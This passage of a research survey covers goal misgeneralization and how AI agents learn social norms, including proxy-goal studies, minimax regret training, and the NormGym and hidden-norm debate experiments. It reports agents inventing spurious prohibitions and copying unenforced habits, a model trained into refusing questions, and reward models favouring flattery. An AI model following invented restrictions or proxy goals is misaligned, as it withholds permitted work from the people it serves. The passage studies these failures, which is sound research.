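$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and the agent explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, the agent explanation was millions of times more probable for a path that led straight to the goal's old position. For a policy that wandered at random from unfamiliar starting points, the device explanation was somewhat more probable. The calculation soon becomes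 intractable in larger worlds, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition sets no threshold for low reward.

### How widely the term should apply

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem more broadly as one in which a learned system competently pursues an undesired goal that works well in training but badly in new situations, even though the designer's specification was correct. They contrast this with *specification gaming*, in which the system exploits a flaw in the specification.

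This definition does not require reinforcement learning, so Shah and colleagues also apply it to shortcuts in image classifiers. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) mentions two well-known examples. One classifier used snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves, and another called skin lesions malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. If the term is applied this broadly, a norm model that learns tray colour from correct labels has itself misgeneralized.

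Supporters of using the term broadly argue that the mechanism is the same in each case, because two goals fit the training data but call for different outputs on later inputs. They also say that "goal" need only mean whatever goal best describes the system's behaviour. One reply to the essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* makes this argument with the husky classifier, whose outputs fit both "is this a husky?" and "is there snow?" until someone shows it a husky on grass.

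The essay objects to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the system had the right concept and extended it wrongly. Evolution favoured primates that left more descendants, but the primates never had a concept of genetic fitness, so those that invented condoms were not extending that concept badly. The essay also warns that the term lumps together two problems with different solutions. An AI might pursue one concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases, or it might have a mixture of unrelated goals that happened to make people happy during training. A co-author of the CoinRun paper replied that the first problem would not count as goal misgeneralization if the AI still does well on its training objective.

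Langosco and colleagues note that it is hard to separate a failure of ability from a failure of goal in a system that only labels things, such as an image classifier. The CoinRun agent visibly kept its skill at dodging enemies while heading for the wrong place, but when a classifier calls a husky a wolf, there is only the wrong label to judge by.

For norm models, the narrow use of "goal misgeneralization" is more practical, because the wide use covers both a norm model that judges by tray colour and a policy that goes by the counter, and the hospital has to repair these separately. It is still useful to know that both faults come from training data in which the right and wrong features always or almost always occur together.

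### Which proxy an agent learns

When several features predict the reward equally well, the reward cannot determine which one the agent will use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this comparison had favoured the gem because the agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, and shrinking hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove the difference and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most agents that had learned to reach a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

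The proposed explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light, which reach the network as separate inputs, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red input barely detects a green line and goes for the gem, while one that relies on the green input can detect both objects. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and a red line. Much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape therefore came from chance differences in training.

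Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goals and the order of training, and found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They used 108 such training pipelines and another 190 that added a distracting object. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes, and recorded which object it reached first.

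The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, as in chess ratings, and could then predict the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Crosses had the strongest effect on later choices and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Training order also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first goal after a second training stage that did not reward those features. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new one.

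To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*, a method that simulates how training changes the value of each feature instead of training a network. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises them until the total reaches 1. Each feature $f$ of the goal rises by

$$\Delta_f = (1 - v_{\text{goal}})\,\frac{k_f}{\sum_{g} k_g}$$

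where $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal's value before this stage, $k_f$ is the feature's *salience*, or how fast the network learns it, and the sum covers all the goal's features. Suppose that shapes have a salience of 4 and colours a salience of 1, and that an agent trains first on red crosses and then on red rings.

| Feature | After red crosses | After red crosses, then red rings | After red rings only |
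|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The agent now values a blue cross at 0.80 and a blue ring at 0.64, so it prefers the cross, although its latest training rewarded only rings. Red already had some value when the second stage began, so the ring could gain less.

The full method also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It describes all 298 agents with 57 shared settings. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

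Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. Given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, neither study supports a general rule that agents favour shape over colour or the reverse. But if early goals persist in other agents too, a hospital robot that has learned to avoid red trays may keep avoiding them after further training in a ward that has none.

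### Training on the worst cases

Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected value, the average reward over the training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can leave a system pursuing a proxy goal when situations in which the proxy and true goals require different behaviour are rare.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of separating situations in training. If total reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training gets only within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may settle on the proxy policy. Suppose 0.5% of training situations separate the goals and training gets within 1% of the optimum. If 90% of situations after deployment separate them, and the agent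 can lose more than 0.8 in each, its average loss can exceed 0.72. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead, the gap between the reward a policy earns in a situation and the most that any policy could earn there. An adversary picks the mix of situations $\Lambda$ with the highest regret $G$, and the policy trains to reduce it:

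$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

If the agent runs to the corner of a maze regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the designer does not need to know what the proxy is. A policy that did the best thing in every situation would have no regret, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of those situations.

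The guarantee does assume that:

- the designer can train the agent in separating situations once the adversary finds them,
- the reward is correct in those situations,
- the agent can observe which situation it is in, and
- the adversary really finds the worst mix.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect, and a modified version covers agents that observe only part of their situation. But the guarantee assumes that the reward is correct, which it isn't if the norm model is wrong. Minimax regret can therefore repair the policy but not the norm model. If the penalties depend on tray colour, the adversary will search for cases where the robot departs from the tray-colour rule, and training on those cases will make the robot follow that rule more strictly.

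The tests used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the tests, where an agent with the wrong goal collected more keys than it needed.

Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels failed in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of them separated the goals. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%. The most advanced one, which could also make new levels by modifying existing ones, was robust in all three tasks when it had access to the highest possible reward in each level, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

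The highest achievable reward is rarely known in practice. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in the key task, because the agent seldom came close to that reward by chance. When there were no separating levels, the method worked only if its modifications could create some.

Training can also make behaviour worse in situations it leaves out. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model's accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although only the labels differed.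 The rewards were always correct, but they reinforced Alice's behaviour, which includes refusing B questions. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common.

### Feedback from a language model

Another attempted remedy uses a language model to detect the ambiguity. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, returned to the maze with cheese near the upper right corner. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its choices. They finished training the agent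 in the original mazes with this new reward.

The agent then found the cheese more often in testing for seven of the region sizes, and about as often as before for three others. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, so the method did not help where the two goals were hardest to separate.

The remedy also replaces a correct reward with a learned one, which can have its own errors. GPT-4 favoured whichever run it was shown second, and the researchers reduced this bias by asking about each pair in both orders. When the reward model clearly preferred one run, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

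## What language-model agents infer when they learn norms from a community

A designer can also put a language model directly into a community and let it work out the norm. The model watches what members do and whom they sanction, writes down a rule and acts on it. That written rule is the norm model, and anyone can read it. If the model has learned a spurious correlate, it writes a rule that nobody enforces, such as "stay away from the display shelves". Two studies from late 2026 tested whether agents can tell an enforced norm from habits that merely accompany it, and their results seem at first to disagree.

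### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn and colleagues place a newcomer in a group that debates hard multiple-choice questions. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the two established members are both GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Debate helps the newcomer because it can read the members' reasoning and revise its answer. But they share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a norm that nobody has told it about. Otherwise they answer "No response," so the newcomer can tell that something was wrong but not what.

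Of the 48 norms, 38 are instructions that a program can check, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve invented words. For example, a message may have to begin with "gramblix" or replace every "and" with "drendal". The norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot predict them from how people usually behave.

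Each run covered 50 questions. At the start the newcomer mostly watched, and towards the end it mostly took part. With nothing but a record of its last ten debates it hardly ever followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues ran this version on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. They therefore added a *normative module*, a separate language model that edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

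- Direct Edit reads the members' past messages and rewrites the newcomer's message to match their patterns, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first sums up the rule in a sentence or two and then edits the message to fit it.
- Contrastive also reads the newcomer's refused messages and looks for what they lack.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member takes the rule to be and how strongly that member enforces it, then combines these estimates into one rule.

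When there were no confounding habits, the results depended heavily on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano about 35%. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were fairly easy to follow, but those that required an exact count had a success rate of only 17%. Small differences in wording could have a large effect. Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B followed the norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but did so less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax".

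The Contrastive module's editing instructions call for plain text without special characters, but 16 of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may explain some of the module's many scores of exactly zero.

### Habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members personal habits, taken from the same list as the norms. The group might enforce the lightning bolt, for instance, while one member also liked to use stars. Nobody lost access to the debate for leaving out a star. They measured the rate of *over-imitation*, the copying of habits that no norm requires, as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one such habit.

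The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run the group required only the lightning bolt, but a Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must include the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also assigned the bolt to marking paragraphs and the star to marking points in a list. In another run the group required a star, but a Contrastive module wrote a rule about "velmish" and missed the star.

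The members' messages contained enough information to avoid this mistake. If only one member uses stars, the other member's messages contain the bolt without the star and still get answers. The newcomer could also test this by sending a message with only the bolt. Its refused messages are much less useful because early on they lack both marks, so comparing them with the members' messages makes the star look as necessary as the bolt. The two modules that take sanctions into account still copied, though somewhat less than the others. Wynn and colleagues suggest building modules that check whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a given feature.

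A module that doesn't distinguish norms from habits can still copy at least one habit more often than it follows the norm. Suppose there are one norm and three habits, and a module independently reproduces each mark it sees half the time. It follows the norm in 50% of messages but copies at least one habit in $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. The link between following and copying may also partly reflect editing skill, since a model that can't reliably insert a symbol will fail at both. Direct Edit's prompt tells it to match the members' patterns, so it is following instructions when it copies a star.

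Copying also costs nothing in this version. A newcomer that doesn't yet know which mark opens the debate might sensibly use all of them.

Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out at least twelve numbered steps before the answer. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the cap. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every module and model, whereas a selective agent would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, lost over half its task performance and over half its norm-following with every design.

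Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The result fits that conclusion, and the drop was largest where copying had been most common. But the members' messages had also changed. A lightning bolt is harder to notice in the middle of a sonnet, so some of the drop may come from agents failing to find the norm rather than from copying the habits.

### Are children more selective?

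Wynn and colleagues compare the modules unfavourably with children. Psychologists use "over-imitation" in a slightly different sense, to mean copying actions that are visibly unnecessary for the goal. In the original 2005 experiment, an adult added useless steps while taking a treat out of a transparent puzzle box. Young chimpanzees skipped those steps, but three- and four-year-olds copied them. In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 54 studies and concluded that the behaviour is flexible, depends on context and is normally useful.

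Studies of children support this. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which an adult made a bead necklace and touched each bead to her forehead. Children copied the touching only if someone had told them that everyone there always did it. The same paper reports less copying when the demonstrator was absent, a puppet, or a single peer. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying was costly, a pattern the modules did not show.

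But children can also be indiscriminate. According to *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, three-year-olds inferred norms even when the adult had done nothing to suggest one, and enforced them on others. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, had 89 preschoolers watch either someone who had helped a victim or someone who had done the harm. At first the children copied both equally. They preferred the helper only once they knew the task had more than one solution.

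The comparison with children is loose. A child who copies a useless tap on a box may be right that this is how people do it here, whereas Wynn and colleagues decided in advance that the star was not a norm. The children also had a physical goal and could see that the tap did nothing to reach it, but nothing about a chat message shows that a star is useless. No children took part in the debate, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have done.

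### NormGym's communities

Li and colleagues test conduct closer to everyday life in NormGym, their grid world with the public red X. Its ten layouts represent places such as a café, a bank and a post office. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shares the space with five to nine other agents. At each step, the newcomer can move one square or wait.

The 50 norms are arbitrary and fall into four families:

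- Access (12 norms) concerns which squares, doors or seats agents may use.
- Procedure (11) concerns how or when an agent moves, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16) prescribes the shape of the queue, for example a zigzag.
- Allocation (11) shares out seats, doors or space, sometimes by social group.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe sanctions. After every step it can revise its *belief*, a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze the belief and run six test episodes, three in the café with new starting positions and three in a layout the newcomer has never seen. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. *Joint success* requires reaching both goals without violating the norm.

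| Agent | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Ministral was the best of four small open models. The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it had learned it, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm. People can learn these norms by watching. The best human score on each norm, averaged across 25 of the norms, was 88%. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't indicate how well an average person would do.

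Opus 5 lost only four points in the new layouts. If its beliefs had mostly described particular squares of the café, it should have lost far more.

### One added habit and many invented rules

To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded only by imitating the other agents, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The habit was leaving by the same door when the norm concerned how agents move, and pausing after every move when it concerned places or sharing.

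GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms, but its score fell on the two that forbid a particular door. Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the habit itself for the norm, but that it made a similar mistake when the bottom door was forbidden. It took the pauses as signs of queueing and giving way, and wrote rules about those instead of the door.

The final beliefs contained many spurious rules even where nobody had planted a habit. Li and colleagues split each belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol label them. For Opus 5, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning they added something the norm neither stated nor implied. Another 29% only repeated the task instructions, such as to avoid collisions. Of the spurious rules, 41% concerned zones or regions, so these made up about 18% of all the rules Opus 5 wrote. In one case, it correctly described a queue that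 bends left, then added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of.

An agent can hold such beliefs and still succeed in more than half the tests, because joint success counts only violations and unreached goals. If Opus 5 needlessly avoids the display area, it walks a little further but scores the same. A spurious prohibition lowers the score only when it keeps the agent from reaching a goal or when the agent learns it in place of the real norm. In a real café, a robot with the same belief might never restock the display, and this measure would not detect the fault.

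These percentages also depend on a single judge, which was one of the tested models. Li and colleagues checked the judge against 30 human raters, but that check covered a different task, scoring how well a whole belief matched the norm. The raters saw the judge's score and reasons before giving their opinion, and they agreed with about 70% of the scores.

### Evidence the agents left unused

Permitted behaviour is the best evidence against a spurious prohibition. Each time someone walks past a display and nothing happens, a rule against walking there becomes less plausible. Yet the tested models' beliefs hardly improved after they saw compliant behaviour. The models learned more from other agents' violations and most from their own. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

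In the most striking case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned. It kept the belief until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

Part of this may come from how the test stores past steps. The agent's memory covered its last ten steps and up to five older ones that had involved a sanction. At roughly three contrary moves per step, it held about 30 at a time, which should have been plenty. But as Li and colleagues describe it, the memory included the other agents' positions and only the newcomer's own sanctions. Marks on other agents appeared in the picture of the current step. To use the 173 moves, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to notice each time that no mark had appeared and record that in its reasoning. The asymmetry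 between its own violations and everyone else's behaviour is real, but a fuller memory might reduce it.

Fine-tuning did little to help. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate version for each family. The exercises included choosing a permitted action and judging whether someone else's move broke the norm, and practising both together worked best. Accuracy at judging moves on unseen norms did rise, from 53.4% to 83.6%.

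In the full test, however, joint success rose only from zero to seven of 51 episodes (13.7%). Models trained with the other schemes succeeded in at most two episodes. The trained models' beliefs still barely changed after they watched others. They became better at answering questions about a record of past behaviour, but not much better at learning a new norm while acting under it. A larger model might improve more.

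### A reinforcement learner in new layouts

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners, which do not write down beliefs. Each learned a single norm over a million steps in the café, with a penalty for every actual violation. The better version used a convolutional network that took small map grids and some numbers as input. On access norms, its joint success fell from 44.4% in the café (16 of 36 episodes) to 8.3% in new layouts (3 of 36).

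Relying on location would produce this drop, because "do not leave by the left door" and "do not step on this square" forbid the same move in the café but different moves in a new layout. Because the penalties were correct, this would be goal misgeneralization rather than a faulty norm model.

The figures do not establish this, because the networks had trouble with new layouts for other reasons. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties, so that the networks only had to reach their goals, task success across all the norms still fell from 98.3% in the café to 34.3% elsewhere. A network that can't find its way around a new layout will fail there regardless of which norms it has learned. With penalties, the networks spent over half their steps in the café waiting, and in a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. Isolating the effect of place would require counting violations only in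 episodes where the network reached its goals.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the explanation is that the studies used different models. The modules in the debate ran on two small models and one medium-sized one, while the NormGym test with an added habit used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among OpenAI's strongest models when Li and colleagues ran the test. The Claude Sonnet result does not make the two studies comparable, because that agent had no module and barely followed the norm. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

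The sanctions also differ in how narrowly they identify the violation. In NormGym, a red X appears right after a single move, chosen from only five options. In the debate, "No response." follows a whole message, which might have broken a rule about length, symbols, wording or layout. NormGym's agents can also see another agent being sanctioned. The agent that ignored the norm shared the added habit and still got a red X, which is direct evidence that the habit does not satisfy the norm. In the debate, the established members never broke the norm, so the newcomer could see only the refusals it received itself.

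A third test, with more natural sanctions, suggests that the form of a sanction does matter. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six models into simulated group chats with a hidden norm, such as meeting bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. The models apologised or changed course after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of all sanctions, and the weakest model after 57.6%. However, apologising or changing course is easier than finding the norm, and the chats contained no planted habits that the models could confuse with it. The models' usual manner did get in the way. They almost always complied when a group used first names, but only 64.3% of the time when it expected formal address.

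The debate and NormGym used different kinds of habits. In the debate, the norm and the habits were all things to put in a message, drawn from the same list, so a star was in itself no less likely to be the rule than a lightning bolt. In NormGym, the habit always came from a different family than the norm, such as pausing when the rule was about doors. However, all of NormGym's background agents shared the habit, while in the debate habits belonged to individuals. That should have made NormGym's habit harder to dismiss, which counts in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour.

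GPT-5.6 Sol's six perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would do on harder norms. Li and colleagues tested only norms that the model had already solved in every episode, and none of them was about queues, where it had scored just 20.8% in the café. An agent that identifies a norm easily has the least reason to fall back on a habit. Because the norms were chosen for their perfect scores, a plain rerun could also produce a few failures by chance, so the habit may not explain the whole drop on the two door norms.

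Finally, the studies count different things. Wynn and colleagues count every copied habit, even in a message that follows the norm. Copying affects joint success only if it leads to a violation or uses up the 100 steps allowed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had paused after every move like everyone else, it could still have scored 100%. By the same measure, a debater that used the lightning bolt, added an unnecessary star and answered correctly would also have been a complete success.

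## How to find out which features a norm model uses

When an agent writes down its belief about a norm, its designer can check the stated rule. Most norm models return only a score, so a tester has to work out which features the model used. Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of quality, doesn't show which features those are.

Suppose the hospital tests two norm models on 1,000 held-out cases from the ward with the red and white trays. One uses tray colour and is right in 95% of cases, and the other uses the sensor and is right in 90%.

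| | Cases | Accuracy of the colour model | Accuracy of the sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use, red tray | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| In use, white tray | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Idle, red tray | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Idle, white tray | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| All cases together | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Average of the four cells | | 50% | 90% |

Held-out accuracy weights each cell by how common it is. The two cells where colour and use disagree make up 5% of the cases, so the colour model can get all of them wrong and still beat the sensor model. A larger held-out set from the same ward would only measure the misleading 95% more precisely.

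### Crossed test sets

A crossed test set contains every combination of the causal feature and the suspected correlate, and the tester reports accuracy separately for each combination. The tester needs labelled cases and must already have a particular correlate in mind. If accuracy is high when the two features predict the same label and drops sharply when they predict different labels, the model is probably relying on the correlate.

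The collapse can be large in real norm models. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested a BERT-based toxicity classifier on a public set of online comments, divided into 16 subsets by whether they were toxic and which of eight groups they mentioned, such as Muslims or women. The classifier was right on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in the worst subset.

Small cells give rough estimates. If the sensor model gets 22 of the 25 idle items on red trays right, it scores 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. In the cells with 475 cases, the margin is under three points either way. Twenty-five cases are enough to distinguish a model that scores 0% from one that scores 90%, but too few to detect partial reliance on colour. A model whose true accuracy in that cell is 75% would still get 22 or more right about one time in ten.

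A three-point margin of error requires roughly 400 cases per cell. The hospital would have to collect about 16,000 cases in the original ward to find that many idle items on red trays, so staging the items would be better.

However, staging can introduce a new correlate. If one nurse sets up all the mismatched trays during the lunch break, the model may respond to the empty corridor. A low score in one cell can result from something other than a spurious correlate, such as a sensor that works badly on red plastic. Each added yes-or-no correlate also doubles the number of cells, so ten of them and the causal feature make 2,048 combinations. The design can't reveal a correlate that nobody has thought of.

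### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test compares a case with a copy of it that differs in one feature. The tester needs some cases, a way to edit them and a judgment about whether the edit should change the verdict. Write $x_i$ for the original case, $x_i'$ for the copy and $\hat{v}$ for the norm model's estimate. Over $N$ pairs, the average score change is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{v}(x_i') - \hat{v}(x_i)\big)$$

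and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes.

It is worth recording both. The best predictor for the original ward combined tray colour with the sensor, and counted an item as in use if the estimate was above 0.5. Testing that predictor gives these results:

| What the tester changes | Average score change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tray from white to red | +0.67 | 100% |
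| Sensor reading from "idle" to "in use" | +0.32 | 0% |

For an item that the sensor reports as idle, changing the tray from white to red raises the estimate from 0.006 to 0.68. Changing the sensor reading instead, with the tray still white, raises it only to 0.32. The flip rate alone would suggest that the predictor does not use the sensor, but the score change shows that it does, with too little weight to flip the prediction.

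Swapping the tray should never change the verdict, so every flip is an error. Other edits should change it, but the model can flip the wrong way, so a high flip rate isn't necessarily good. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) therefore counts both the pairs in which the two verdicts differ and the pairs in which both are correct. If the verdicts differ in 80 of 100 pairs and both are correct in 60, the model flipped the wrong way in 20 pairs and didn't change its verdict in the other 20. The first count alone would give a high score to a model that reacts to some surface trigger, and the second alone can't distinguish a model that never changes its verdict from one that changes it the wrong way.

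A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some models change some of their verdicts after almost any edit. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), edits meant to push towards a particular verdict on a moral dilemma flipped 9–12% of four models' verdicts. Edits that shifted the perspective flipped 21–27%. A tester who finds that 15% of verdicts flip when the speaker's dialect changes should compare that with the share that flip after an unrelated rewording.

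### Rewriting twice

Swapping a physical tray changes little else. Editing text or pictures is riskier because it can accidentally alter other relevant features. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) borrows the term "fat-hand" for such interventions.

Language models can change other features of a text when asked to change only one. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they had asked it to change something else. To show how such changes distort measurements, they used a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They scrambled words only in the reviews that did, then measured the first letter's effect on a reward model's scores.

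One scrambled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also tidied the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. To separate the vowel's effect from that of the spelling, the rewritten review can be rewritten again to begin with a vowel. This third version also scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

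Let $y$ be a response that has the feature, $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of it with the feature present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$), and $R$ the model's score. The double-rewrite estimate for one response is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Both terms in the double-rewrite estimate come from rewritten text, so any change the rewriter always makes cancels out. As Reber and colleagues scrambled more words, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from the truth, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

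The proof that the average is correct assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. The first assumption can easily fail with norms. If a rewriter makes a sentence more polite when it changes the speaker from a man to a woman, but doesn't make it less polite when it changes a woman to a man, some of the effect of politeness on the score will look like an effect of gender.

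In real reward models, comparing long answers with short ones suggested a much stronger preference for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That is probably too strong as a general claim, since *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards flattery and overconfidence.

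### Finding correlates that nobody suspected

The tests so far need a suspect. UNMASK automates the search for one, in four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on the labelled data and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, provided that the association also holds in a second part of the data.
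3. The program looks at cases where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong, like the idle items on red trays. If the classifier predicts the usual label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes through.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of some examples. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning relevant to the label has survived. If the classifier's probability for the usual label then falls significantly, the classifier was using the pattern.

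Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained model. In one task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The search began with 625 proposals and selected ten patterns.

| Task | Patterns tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 9 | 6 |
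| Is a comment toxic? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Is a sentence from a film review positive? | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Is a full film review positive? | 8 | 0 | not tested |

Results on the first task confirmed some well-known shortcuts. For instance, BERT treated shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. Three patterns that BERT used had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although the training data was the same. A correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a given model relies on it.

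One pattern is a doubtful example of this. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. The test did not show that either model used the pattern, but removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that BERT did use. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

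The toxicity results are the most relevant to norm models. Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women. A simpler search that ranked single words found insults but none of the groups. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's estimate of toxicity by 49 points. That figure overstates the effect of those terms alone, because the edits removed all the known patterns in a comment together. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

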